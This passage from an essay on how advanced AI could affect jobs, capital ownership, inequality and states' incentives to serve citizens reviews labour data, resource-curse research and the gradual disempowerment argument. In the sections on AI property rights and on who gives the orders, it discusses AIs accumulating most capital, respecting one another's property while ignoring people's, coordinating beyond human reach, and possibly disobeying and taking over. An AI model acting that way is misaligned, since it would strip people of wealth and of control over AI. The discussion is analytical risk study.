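Remote work is a weaker explanation for the later widening of the gap. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for remote work, and it grew by four percentage points between mid-2025 and mid-2026, long after the pandemic. The effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate, though, because many jobs that people can do from home are also computer-based jobs that AI can most easily affect. AI probably accounts for some of the recent widening, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

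Unemployment figures are less alarming. In September 2026, Wu found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen both for young graduates and for young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed occupations, and infers that AI is probably not driving the weak job market. This is a good argument against blaming AI for all youth unemployment, but it doesn't rule out job losses within exposed occupations, because people who can't get an office job may find other work or stay in education, in which case they don't count as unemployed.

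Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to a count by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. The count relies on the companies' own explanations, and a company may prefer to tell investors that it is cutting jobs because of AI rather than because of falling sales.

Freelance markets may show changes sooner, because clients set a new price for each project. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a finding that freelance postings in writing and programming fell by about 21 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Upwork (2026) reported that contracts for creative work with generative AI grew by 90 per cent in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13 per cent. These figures imply that freelancers' total earnings from such work rose by about 65 per cent.

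In November, *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study by OpenAI and Upwork, also found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies profit if freelancers adopt AI, and neither result shows what happened to the freelancers who lost the older work.

### More code than finished software

Programming is one of the things AI does best, so it is a good place to look for effects on output. In September 2026, MIT Sloan reported on a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match.

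Other data show a similar gap between activity and results. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) finds that public programming activity on the website GitHub grew in 99 per cent of the 184 economies it covers. But it cautions that the count includes abandoned projects and does not establish how much the output of usable software grew. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) finds that activity in the open-source projects it studied rose briefly after they adopted AI and then declined, with no clear evidence of more testing.

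Human bottlenecks could explain why so much extra code leads to so few extra releases. Suppose a release takes a team 100 hours, with 25 spent writing code and 75 spent deciding what to build, reviewing the code, and fixing what goes wrong. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the release still takes 77.5 hours, so the team can produce only 29 per cent more. Even if writing the code took no time, the gain would be just 33 per cent. Users are another bottleneck, since they have limited time to try new programs.

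While these bottlenecks last, people are still needed, and they may become more valuable because there is more code for them to check. But the 75 hours could eventually be automated. The Remote Labor Index's automated judge shows that AI is still poor at checking difficult work, but it could improve.

### How widely firms use AI

Adoption has grown quickly since the Census Bureau's first figure of 3.7 per cent in 2023. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) notes that the 2023 and 2026 figures are not strictly comparable, because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025. Individuals have adopted AI faster than firms. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the share of people using generative AI at close to 53 per cent within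 three years of its mass-market release.

Neither figure measures how much work AI has taken over. A shop that asks a chatbot to write its advertisements counts as an adopter, just like a company that has closed its customer support department. In Upwork's report, the economist Nick Bloom says he and his colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives and found that most firms had seen little measurable impact so far.

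### Evidence for and against full substitution

These data measure early substitution in some occupations, so they can't confirm or refute the claim that machines will eventually do nearly everything. Even a booming labour market would not refute it, since in some models wages rise for years before they collapse. Several developments would still make the claim more or less likely.

| What to watch | Evidence for full substitution | Evidence against it |
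|---|---|---|
| Whole jobs | AI does a job for months with nobody checking its work | AI passes nearly every test but employers still need people to check it |
| Who loses work | The gap spreads to experienced workers and then to manual jobs | The gap stays among young office workers, or closes |
| New kinds of work | AI does new jobs as soon as they appear | People keep filling new jobs that AI can't do |
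| Pay | Pay falls towards what a machine would cost | Pay keeps rising even where AI can do the same work |
| Labour share | Workers' share of income keeps falling as firms use more AI | Their share is stable although AI can do most tasks |

The labour share can also fall when large companies gain the power to raise prices, so a decline is not necessarily due to AI. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* argues that early employment figures may make a new technology look more harmful than it turns out to be, because job losses show up before job creation. That pattern comes from a period when only people could do most of the new jobs. If AI can do the new jobs too, people may not recover the work they lose.

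## Whether ownership and transfers would protect people without wages

People who lose their jobs to machines could still have an income. Pensioners live on savings, rent and public pensions, and AI might make an economy rich enough for everybody else to do the same. Korinek (2022) argues that if wages fall far, a society can avoid mass misery only through public benefits or widespread ownership of capital, which means everything productive apart from labour, such as machines, buildings and company shares.

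Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, make the most optimistic case. Their company, Mechanize, is trying to bring about full automation. They expect wages to collapse while living standards rise sharply. As a precedent, they cite child labour, which societies outlawed, while paying for schools, once machines had made families rich enough to do without their children's earnings. They calculate that if American output rose tenfold, and tax revenue with it, the government could pay everyone aged 18 or over more than $150,000 a year.

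But tax revenue might not keep up. Governments raise more from taxes on labour than from any other source (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026, *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*), so they would have to find most of the money elsewhere.

Barnett and his co-authors also compare humanity's future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 per cent of the workforce and citizens receive minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month. But Qatari citizens have a state that collects the country's income and decides who may stay. The comparison is encouraging only if people keep similar control over an AI economy. It is also less encouraging for people in countries that own few of the machines.

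### A smaller share and a lower standard of living

Suppose that people own the whole economy, which produces 100 units a year. Machines then raise output to 10,000 units, while the share that people own falls to 1 per cent. People still receive 100 units, so they can buy as much as before. But they are much poorer relative to whoever owns the other 99 per cent, who now decides what most of the economy is used for.

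That changes if land and energy become more expensive. Suppose people used to spend 80 units on goods and services and 20 on land and energy, and could have survived on 5 units of each. All prices in the table are in terms of goods.

| Price of land and energy | Cost of what people used to buy | Cost of survival | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 times higher | 120 | 15 | 100 |
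| 10 times higher | 280 | 55 | 100 |
| 20 times higher | 480 | 105 | 100 |
| 100 times higher | 2,080 | 505 | 100 |

Any rise in the price makes people poorer in absolute terms, unless new inventions such as better medicines make up for it. Once the price passes 19 times its old level, they can't afford to live.

Such a rise is possible in an economy that has grown a hundredfold. If the amount of land stays the same and landowners receive the same share of total income, rents also rise a hundredfold. Energy is less of a problem, because an AI economy could produce more of it. People who own the land they live on would escape the higher rents, so the kind of property they own matters as well as the amount.

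Beren Millidge argues in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* that people could lose most of their share of capital without any theft. He compares them to the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began. The best returns then came from factories and railways, and many industrialists started with a small loan and reinvested their profits. Similarly, AIs that could own property might start with very little, and their wealth might grow faster than older investments. People might not be able to protect their share by buying a stake in everything, because even today nobody can invest in every start-up.

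How quickly existing owners' share of the economy shrinks depends on how much of it they keep in each round of growth. If they keep 99 per cent of their share each time, it takes about 458 rounds to fall to a hundredth of its original size. If they keep half, it takes seven. If the economy also doubled in each of those seven rounds, they would end up with the same income they started with. Millidge thinks existing owners today probably keep less than half of new value, but this is a guess, and the argument is far less urgent if the true figure is close to 99 per cent.

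Commenters on Millidge's essay objected that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still rich. Others replied that we forget the many noble families that didn't survive. Millidge accepts that a minor rich person today probably lives better than a powerful lord did several centuries ago. He expects people's living standards to rise for a long time while their power declines, although he does not rule out AIs eventually making energy too expensive for them.

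### When a few people own the machines

People might keep control of the capital and still be in trouble, because most own very little of it. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discuss this possibility in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns.

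Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because extra tools are of little use without more workers to use them. When the rich accumulated more capital, its returns therefore fell and wages rose. If robots could do the work without people, this would no longer happen. Nearly all income would then go to the owners of capital, and most of it to those who started rich and kept reinvesting.

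Trammell and Patel measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The poorer half of Americans own about 1 per cent of those shares, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Many poorer families own a house, but automation would add little to the value of a cheap one. Trammell and Patel suggest that even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns, the coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95, compared with the highest on record for any country, 0.63.

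Differences in saving would widen the gap further. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and earn a return of 20 per cent a year. One reinvests nine-tenths of its earnings and the other reinvests half. After 50 years the first family is 33 times richer than the second. The second is still 117 times richer than it was at the start, so it is poorer only in relative terms, but a family that started with no wealth would still have none.

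In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) objects that capital's share of income can rise a long way without reaching 100 per cent. For labour's share to vanish while people still earn wages, capital has to keep accumulating for ever, and investors will keep adding to it only while the returns are high enough. Rapid progress makes those returns harder to achieve because machines become obsolete sooner. If savers want 4 per cent a year and a chip loses 30 per cent of its value each year, the chip has to earn 34 per cent of its price annually. A shortage of land could also reduce returns.

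This objection is important because a small share of a much larger economy can still mean higher wages, as in the earlier example of human-made services. But Albrecht's argument does not show that capital's share would stop rising before labour's became negligible.

Another critic, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, commented that AIs would probably end up owning the capital, rather than the heirs of today's rich. Trammell and Patel's forecast assumes that human owners can make AIs work for them and keep what the AIs produce. If they can't, inequality among people will matter much less than whether people own anything.

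### Whether AIs would respect human property

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, finds it contradictory to imagine AI dominating the economy while property law stays stable, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. But several writers have argued that even AIs with no concern for people would have a reason to keep the law.

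The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that people could live comfortably on their property for a long time if AIs kept the peace with them under the same law that the AIs used among themselves. Someone choosing a country to retire to similarly needs the locals to respect property, but doesn't need skills that the locals want. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, proposes legal freedoms that would let AIs pursue their own goals openly. He has also argued that AIs that owned wealth would put it at risk by robbing people, because this would weaken property rights.

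Guive Assadi gives the fullest version of this argument in *The case for AI property rights*. He notes that the other 49 American states could amend the Constitution and seize everything in Alaska, worth about $1 trillion. He thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards, and the economy would collapse. Trade gives AIs a reason for peace only while people have something to sell, but Assadi's argument is meant to apply even when they don't. An AI that helped seize property from people who were no longer useful might lose its own property once a newer model made it useless too.

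Soares and Yudkowsky reply in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another supplement to their book, that AIs could respect one another's property and ignore ours. If you saw a farmer take eggs from his hens, you wouldn't think he was likely to rob you. AIs might also be able to inspect one another's minds for honesty and so make agreements that people could not join.

Assadi answers that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so AIs would still have to judge one another partly by past behaviour. He also expects many kinds of AI to spend years working in organisations with people, so the world would not obviously divide into AIs against humans. He accepts that this protection fails if one AI becomes dominant, or if AIs coordinate so well that they no longer need property law.

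Ownership has sometimes protected weaker groups from stronger ones and sometimes failed to. Assadi points out that some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule and until 1948, although Britain was much stronger. But the British governed large parts of India through local princes, which gave them a practical reason to let the princes keep their property. People with nothing to offer would not have this protection.

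The Cherokees had made treaties with the United States and had taken up the kind of farming that American governments encouraged. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over their territory. The federal government removed them from their lands in the south-east anyway. Assadi argues that this was irrational even for the Americans, because other tribes became less willing to trust American offers and the Indian wars grew worse. That may be true, but American citizens still trusted their own property rights, so the government could dispossess outsiders without destroying the law that protected citizens.

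The Cherokee case is the more worrying precedent, because people would be in the position of the outsiders. Assadi's best answer is to bring AIs into human legal systems early, so that people and AIs share the same courts and kinds of contract before AIs become stronger. But the host of AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) asks what people would own if AIs owned themselves. They could still own land and companies, but they would have given up the most productive capital in the hope of keeping the rest.

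### Taxes, public funds and timing

People who own little would need transfers even if the law protected everyone's property. Trammell and Patel favour a steep, progressive tax on capital, especially high taxes on large inheritances, and perhaps a grant for every baby. They argue that if democracy lasts, redistribution should be easier after full automation because governments will no longer need to let people keep high incomes as a reward for hard work.

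Owners could avoid such a tax by investing elsewhere. Suppose they have equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. If they invest all their earnings in the other, it will have twice as much capital as the first after roughly a decade at returns of 5 per cent a year, but within a year at returns of 100 per cent. Trammell and Patel therefore think governments would need to agree on a global tax. They admit this would be hard, since a country that refused might attract enough capital to outgrow all the others.

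Owners cannot move land abroad to avoid a tax, but a tax on natural resources cannot raise more than their owners earn from them. Trammell and Patel put those earnings at about 5 per cent of world income. If land became scarce enough to endanger people, the tax would raise much more.

Irwin and his co-authors propose a "token tax", a surcharge on the use of AI models. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process and companies bill for. At a rate of 10 per cent, the government would collect ten cents on each dollar spent on tokens. The country where people use the AI would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would also benefit. The cloud companies that run the models could check how many tokens had been sold.

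But the proposal exempts AI that businesses use to make other things. A household would pay the tax on a chatbot but not on the AI that designed its car. If most AI were used inside companies, the tax would miss much of what AI produced. It would also be hard to collect from people who ran models on their own computers.

A government could instead own capital and share out the returns. The blogger David Shapiro, in *Post-Labor Economics Explained in 8 Minutes*, recommends building up public funds like those of Norway and Alaska. A fund would give people a claim on profits without requiring them to choose investments. It would also keep them from selling their shares, which a family without wages might never be able to buy back. But citizens would have to trust whoever controlled the fund, and it could miss the most profitable companies if those remained private.

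Irwin and colleagues argue that governments must pass AI taxes before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Workers can strike, and a government that depends on their taxes loses revenue when they do. Once machines do the work, a strike no longer causes anyone to lose money. People would then have to rely on votes, goodwill or rights they had already secured.

Acting too early can also hurt workers. Albrecht warns that taxing capital while labour still matters reduces investment and so lowers wages. A government could pass the law now with a low rate that rises automatically as labour's share of income falls. People would then secure their claim while they still had bargaining power, and most of the tax would come later, when fewer people depended on wages.

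### What would make ownership protective

Ownership would protect people without wages only if nearly everyone owned enough to live on, either directly or through a public fund. High average wealth would not support the quarter of Americans who now have none. People would also need some protection against losing their holdings through debt, fraud or one bad investment, since they could no longer rebuild them by working.

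Ownership would protect people without wages only if their property rights could be enforced against the strongest parties in the economy. Shares are worth little if the AIs that run the company can ignore its shareholders, or if the machines that enforce property rights obey only a few owners. A large fortune would not solve this problem.

Finally, people's income would have to keep up with the price of what they need to live. In the example above, a pension that just covered survival would have to rise from 10 units to 55 if land and energy became ten times more expensive. A pension that rose only with the price of manufactured goods would stay at 10. People could avoid this risk by owning enough land and energy supply for their own needs, or the law could guarantee them a fixed physical amount of each.

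## Whether states would still serve citizens they no longer need

Every protection for people without wages, from a public fund to a guaranteed supply of energy, depends on the state continuing to provide it. So far, governments have had selfish reasons to look after their people. They need taxes, and healthy, educated workers pay more tax. They need soldiers, police, and officials to run courts and tax offices. They also need most people to obey the law most of the time without police supervision.

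AI could weaken all of these reasons. A government could tax AI companies instead of wages, software could do much of officials' work, and armed drones could do part of soldiers' work. Citizens' consent would still make a country easier to govern, but a ruler with cheap surveillance and obedient machines would need less of it.

Soldiers and officials also protect people by refusing orders. In February 1917, troops in Petrograd joined the crowds they had been firing on, and the tsar abdicated within days. In 1920, Wolfgang Kapp seized Berlin with a few thousand soldiers, but his coup collapsed in less than a week because workers went on strike and senior civil servants refused to work for him. Machines that obeyed whoever controlled them would have kept both men in power longer.

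### A ruler's choice

Suppose a ruler cares only about income and staying in power. The ruler can pay for schools, clinics and pensions, or neglect people and use force against anyone who objects. Serving them is the better choice if

**extra tax revenue + repression avoided + (added risk of losing power × value of power) > cost of services**

Extra tax revenue comes from people producing more when they receive services. Repression avoided is what the ruler would otherwise spend on controlling angry people. Neglect also raises the ruler's risk of losing power, because repression can fail. The table uses invented numbers to show how AI could change each term.

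| Situation | Extra tax revenue | Repression avoided | Added risk × value of power | Total benefit | Cost of services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 25 | 10 | 5% × 200 = 10 | 45 | 30 |
| AI does the paid work | 0 | 10 | 5% × 1,000 = 50 | 60 | 30 |
| AI also does the policing | 0 | 2 | 0.5% × 1,000 = 5 | 7 | 30 |
| AI also makes services cheap | 0 | 2 | 0.5% × 1,000 = 5 | 7 | 3 |

When AI takes over paid work, the ruler no longer gains tax revenue by serving people. But the country is now much richer, so the ruler has more to lose in a revolt and will pay more to prevent one. If power were still worth only 200, the total benefit of serving people would be 20, and the ruler would cut services. Automated policing does more damage in this example, because it makes repression cheaper and more likely to work. In the last row, the ruler serves people again because keeping them content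 takes so little.

Real rulers choose how much to provide, so they can make the same comparison for each additional unit of spending. A selfish ruler will stop when the next unit would bring in less than it costs.

In a democracy, leaders can lose power by losing an election. An elected leader doesn't own the country's wealth, so suppose office is worth only 100 to them. If neglecting people makes defeat 40 percentage points more likely, that alone justifies spending up to 40 on services, provided that a leader who loses an election has to leave.

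### The comparison with oil

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states with advanced AI would behave like rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource and little on taxes from their people's work. An oil-rich rentier state, for example, gains little by building good schools, because they don't increase oil production. Political scientists and economists use the term "resource curse" for the harm that such wealth can do. Drago and Laine use "intelligence curse" to mean that governments and companies that get their income from AI lose their incentive to invest in people.

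Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's revenue. If taxes on AI companies became as important to other governments, they would take that as a sign that the curse had begun.

Some writers expect advanced AI to weaken states' incentive to serve their citizens more than oil wealth does in the resource curse. Oil runs out, so an oil state has some reason to develop other industries, and it still needs people as soldiers, officials and engineers. AI would not run out, and it could also do those jobs.

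*The Intelligence Curse* uses the Democratic Republic of Congo as an example, which has minerals worth more than $24 trillion yet is among the world's five poorest countries. But those minerals are still in the ground, so they don't free the government from needing taxes, and Congo has also suffered long wars. A reader in the essay's LessWrong discussion objected that Congo differs in too many ways from Norway, the essay's success story, for the two to show how resources affect a country. Comparisons of many countries are better evidence of that effect.

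### Whether oil hinders democracy

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) carried out the first careful statistical test, using data from 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He rated how democratic each government was on a scale from 0 to 10. He then tested whether a state's oil exports, as a share of its economy, predicted its rating five years later, after allowing for its earlier rating, average income, Muslim population and OECD membership.

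In Ross's model, a country that depended on oil as heavily as Kuwait or Nigeria in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points on its democracy rating because of it. New oil did more harm in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800 a year, the model predicts that finding $10 billion a year of oil would lower the rating by 0.93 points. With an average income of $8,000, the same oil would lower it by only 0.16. Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect, which makes sense if the problem is money that reaches the state without many people working for it.

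Ross was less successful at explaining how oil hinders democracy. One theory is that people demand a say in government when it taxes them, as they did in early modern England. When he took account of how heavily states relied on personal and corporate taxes, the effect of oil shrank by 17 per cent. It shrank by 7 per cent when he took account of government spending, which can buy support, and by 6 per cent when he took account of military spending. Each theory may explain part of the effect, but most of it remains unexplained. The political scientist John Waterbury doubted the tax theory because heavy taxes in the Middle East had led to revolts but not to demands for democracy.

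A more serious problem is that oil states may differ from other states in lasting ways that have nothing to do with oil. Many are in the Middle East, for example, and Ross's estimate of oil's effect fell by about 40 per cent when he allowed for the histories of that region and sub-Saharan Africa. Researchers can remove all such differences by looking only at changes within each country, a method called fixed effects. Ross reports in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

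Haber and Menaldo (2011) centred their criticism on this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*. They collected data going back to 1800 and found no resource curse within countries over time. In their main test, which covered 163 countries, more oil was associated with slightly more democracy. They also examined 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. As resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in only eight of them and to rise in 19.

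Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and concluded that both sides were partly right. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and until the 1970s foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then took over the industry, and according to one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. If the curse comes from what rulers do with oil money, there is no reason to expect it before they received much of that money.

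The timing fits. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it became democracies more than twice as often as those with it, or five times as often if only countries that produced at least $500 of oil per person count as oil producers.

Andersen and Ross also found a mistake in the study of 53 countries. Many oil states did become more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil moved much further toward democracy. Oil may therefore have slowed democratic change in the oil states, even though they became more democratic.

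When Andersen and Ross allowed oil's effect on democracy to change around 1980, it became negative even with fixed effects. But its size depends heavily on the year they choose. An increase in oil income of about $2,600 per person lowers a country's democracy rating over five years by 1 point out of 100 if they place the change in 1980, and by 4.7 points if they place it in 1984. They estimate that oil explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in democracy within oil-producing countries after 1984, and they acknowledge that they can't prove that government control of the profits was the cause.

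Later work suggests that the effect depends on the government a country already has. In *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, Caselli and Tesei (2016) also looked at changes within countries. They found that when income from resources suddenly rose, democracies and the most firmly established dictatorships stayed as they were, while moderately established dictatorships became harsher.

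The best reading of this research is that oil has helped dictators stay in power since about 1980 but has not usually turned democracies into dictatorships. Ross (2018), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, accepts that most studies are consistent with some kind of resource curse but notes that researchers still disagree about how it works. Some political scientists still attribute the pattern to particular events in the Middle East and North Africa rather than to oil in general.

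These studies support only part of the intelligence curse argument. They measure democracy rather than how well governments look after people, and one theory of the resource curse is that oil states spend generously to keep their people quiet. The studies are therefore better evidence that a state that doesn't depend on its citizens for income can ignore their wishes than that it will let them go hungry.

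### Norway, Equatorial Guinea and Oman

When Norway discovered oil in 1969, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905. It also had honest officials, reliable courts and a press that scrutinised the government. Drago and Laine put the country's oil fund at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person.

Equatorial Guinea became a dictatorship soon after independence in 1968. Teodoro Obiang took power in a coup in 1979, and when large-scale oil production began in the 1990s, the money went mainly to the small group around him. In both countries, the institutions that existed before the oil determined who benefited from it. This matches what Caselli and Tesei found for democracies and firmly established dictatorships.

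But Norway is a less reassuring precedent for AI than it looks. Drago and Laine report that oil provides only about 30 per cent of the state's revenue, so Norwegian governments have always depended on people's work for much of the rest. They have also needed Norwegians as soldiers and officials. Nobody knows whether Norway's institutions would have survived if the state had not needed its people in any of these ways.

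Oman shows that a dictator may have reasons to be generous. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each country received a little over $8,000 per person a year from its resources between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The comparison is a little unfair, because Oman had been exporting oil since 1967 and had much longer to spend the money. But Equatorial Guinea's rate was still above the African average after more than a decade of large oil revenues.

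Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt. Sultan Qaboos of Oman came to power in 1970, during a left-wing rebellion in the south. This is the situation in the second row of the table, where people produce no revenue for the ruler but can still threaten him.

Drago and Laine answer that a ruler who provides welfare out of fear can stop when the fear passes. They expect AI to detect most plots early, and cheap armed drones to make an uprising hopeless. This reply is strong if only the government has such machines, but cheap drones could also help rebels who can obtain them.

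### Soldiers, votes and taxes

Rulers' need for people has already fallen somewhat once, when mass armies declined. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) uses data on the armies of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. Armies grew very large in the nineteenth century because railways could move and supply them. They shrank in the late twentieth century as missiles and other precise long-range weapons made huge numbers of soldiers less useful. The data contain little sign of a turning point at the French Revolution, which historians often credit with creating the mass army. If technology determines how many soldiers a state wants, autonomous weapons could reduce the number much further.

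People often used military service to argue for the vote. Swedish reformers had a slogan demanding one vote and one gun for every man. In 1918, after four years of war, Britain gave the vote to almost all men over 21, about two-fifths of whom could not vote before. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam.

Mass armies were neither necessary nor sufficient for democracy. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers, and the Soviet Union conscripted tens of millions of people without allowing free elections. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that Western elites extended the vote mainly to prevent revolution. That explanation depends on people's power to revolt, which AI might also reduce.

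The evidence on taxation is more systematic. *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, a 2012 paper by Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, compares how inheritance tax rates changed between 1816 and 2000 in countries that did and did not mobilise for mass warfare, and in countries that did and did not extend the vote. Mass warfare led to much higher taxes on large inheritances, but extending the vote made little difference. Income taxes followed a similar pattern. The top rate in the United States rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918.

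Scheve and Stasavage explain this in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) mainly by people's ideas of fairness. If the state forced poor men to risk their lives while rich men stayed at home and profited from the war, people thought the rich should at least pay for it. That argument lost force when states stopped fighting with mass armies, and top tax rates later fell.

Votes alone might not make the owners of AI share their wealth. If people no longer contributed work or military service, they would need another argument for taxing the owners heavily. They could point out that AI learned from what millions of people had written, for example, but nobody knows whether that would persuade voters as well as soldiers' sacrifices did.

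On the other hand, Americans did not lose the vote when the draft ended in 1973. France stopped conscripting young men in 2001 and still has one of the world's most generous welfare states. But both governments still needed workers and taxpayers, so these cases show only that people can keep their rights and benefits after losing one source of bargaining power.

### People whom states support without needing them

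The most obvious objection to the intelligence curse argument is that governments already support millions of people who do no paid work. OECD countries spend about a fifth of their output on pensions, health care and other social programmes, and much of this goes to people who will never work again.

Self-interest can explain some of this spending. Children will become workers, and today's workers support pensions partly because they expect to need them. But self-interest doesn't explain why states pay for the lifelong care of people with severe disabilities, who will never repay it in taxes. States do this because families and other voters care about these people. The objection is therefore right that people don't have to be useful to receive support.

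But disabled people also benefit from living among a majority who work, pay taxes and could make trouble for a government that abandoned them. If AI did all the work, everyone else would depend just as much on the government's goodwill. Nearly all voters would need support, so they would have more reason to demand it, but they could no longer back up that demand by striking.

Citizens would still have their votes, which are probably their best protection once their work loses its value. Sudden oil wealth has not usually harmed established democracies. In the model, too, an elected leader who fears defeat will pay for services even if people produce nothing. But votes protect people only if the loser gives up power. Leaders who refuse have always needed human soldiers and officials to support them. A leader with an automated army might not need anyone's support, so votes could stop protecting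 people.

Norms might also keep governments generous after their incentives change. Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions change slowly, but argue that incentives outweigh norms in the long run. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who found that almost all farming societies became strict hierarchies, unlike the foraging societies before them. Industrial states later gave people more freedom, partly because they needed educated workers and inventive scientists. Like Trammell and Patel, Drago and Laine worry that a country with heavier taxes could fall behind its rivals.

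Morris's examples are persuasive about change over centuries, but they don't show how long a norm would last after people stopped being useful. The pressure of competition depends on how much growth a generous country gives up. If two economies start at the same size, and one doubles every year while the other grows by 98 per cent a year because its government spends more on its people, the second will be about 10 per cent smaller than the first after ten years. That gap might matter in an arms race between equals, but most governments could probably accept it. In a very rich economy, a small share of output would be enough to support everyone, so even a weak norm could protect people's living standards, though not necessarily their power to replace the government.

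### Who gives the orders

A state would have no selfish reason to serve people only if its revenue came from something other than their work. It might not have such revenue even if AI replaced most workers. Before the 1970s, many governments received only a modest share of the profits from their own oil, and a country whose people used foreign AI might be in a similar position. Its government would lose the taxes on wages without gaining much from AI, and might be unable to afford to help people even if it wanted to.

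The state would also have to be able to control people without other people's help. If its drones still needed human mechanics and operators, those people could refuse to take part, as the soldiers in Petrograd did. Developers could try to build machines that would also refuse orders to fire on a peaceful crowd or defy a court. But anyone who could retrain the machines might be able to remove the refusal, so this would protect people only if no single leader could order the retraining.

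Who controls the AI therefore matters. If legislatures, courts, local governments and ordinary citizens all had capable AI that a leader could not switch off, the leader would have to bargain with them. For this reason, Drago and Laine propose spreading AI widely, and want it to work for individual users as well as large organisations. But AI that could protect a citizen from the state might also help a criminal build a weapon, so they want to strengthen defences against such dangers at the same time.

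The reader who criticised the Congo example also objected that the scenario seems to assume AI will become able to do every job without becoming dangerous. If AI disobeyed the people in charge, the danger would be a takeover instead. That objection is a good reason not to treat the intelligence curse as the only likely outcome, but if AI stayed obedient, how people were treated would still depend on whom it obeyed. Dividing control among a few dozen companies and officials might not help, since they could protect their own interests from one another and still leave out everyone else.

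## How losses of influence in the economy, politics and culture could reinforce one another

If a few dozen officials and executives controlled all the AI, most people would lose their influence. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that even those few might eventually lose theirs. People could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture together, with each loss making the others worse, until nobody could reverse the process. This could happen without any AI seeking power.

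### The argument in steps

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well at present.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, and partly because they cannot function without people's work, thought and cooperation.
3. AI becomes a better or cheaper replacement for people in most of these roles, and competition leads organisations to use it.
4. Institutions then have less reason to serve people, and people have less power to make them.
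5. Influence that people lose in one system weakens their position in the others.
6. Eventually people have too little influence left to recover what they have lost.

The conference version of the paper, *Position*, gives voting and consumer choice as examples of deliberate steering. The other kind of protection, institutions' need for human participation, is easier to overlook because no society has ever had to do without it. People could lose it if their wages fall or if governments no longer need taxpayers.

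The fifth step distinguishes this argument from separate worries about jobs and governments. People without wages have less money for campaigns, unions and newspapers, so politicians can more easily ignore them. Weaker laws then let companies automate faster. If AI also produces most of what people read and watch, it may affect whether they object to these changes.

The argument also assumes that AI keeps improving throughout. *Why do we need social singularity?* points out that gradual scenarios generally combine unbroken technical progress with a steady loss of human influence. A slump or a revolt could interrupt that progress while people still had the power to change course.

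### What kept cultures useful to people

Culture here means the beliefs, customs and stories that people pass on to one another. Until now, a custom has needed living people to practise and teach it. The Shakers, a Christian group that gave up sex, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and have only a handful today. Customs that ruined their followers' health or livelihoods were also at a disadvantage, because a society that kept them was poorer and less admired.

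This protection was never complete, because cultures needed people to be alive and productive but not necessarily happy or free. Chinese families, for example, bound their daughters' feet for centuries, which crippled the girls but did not stop them from working or having children.

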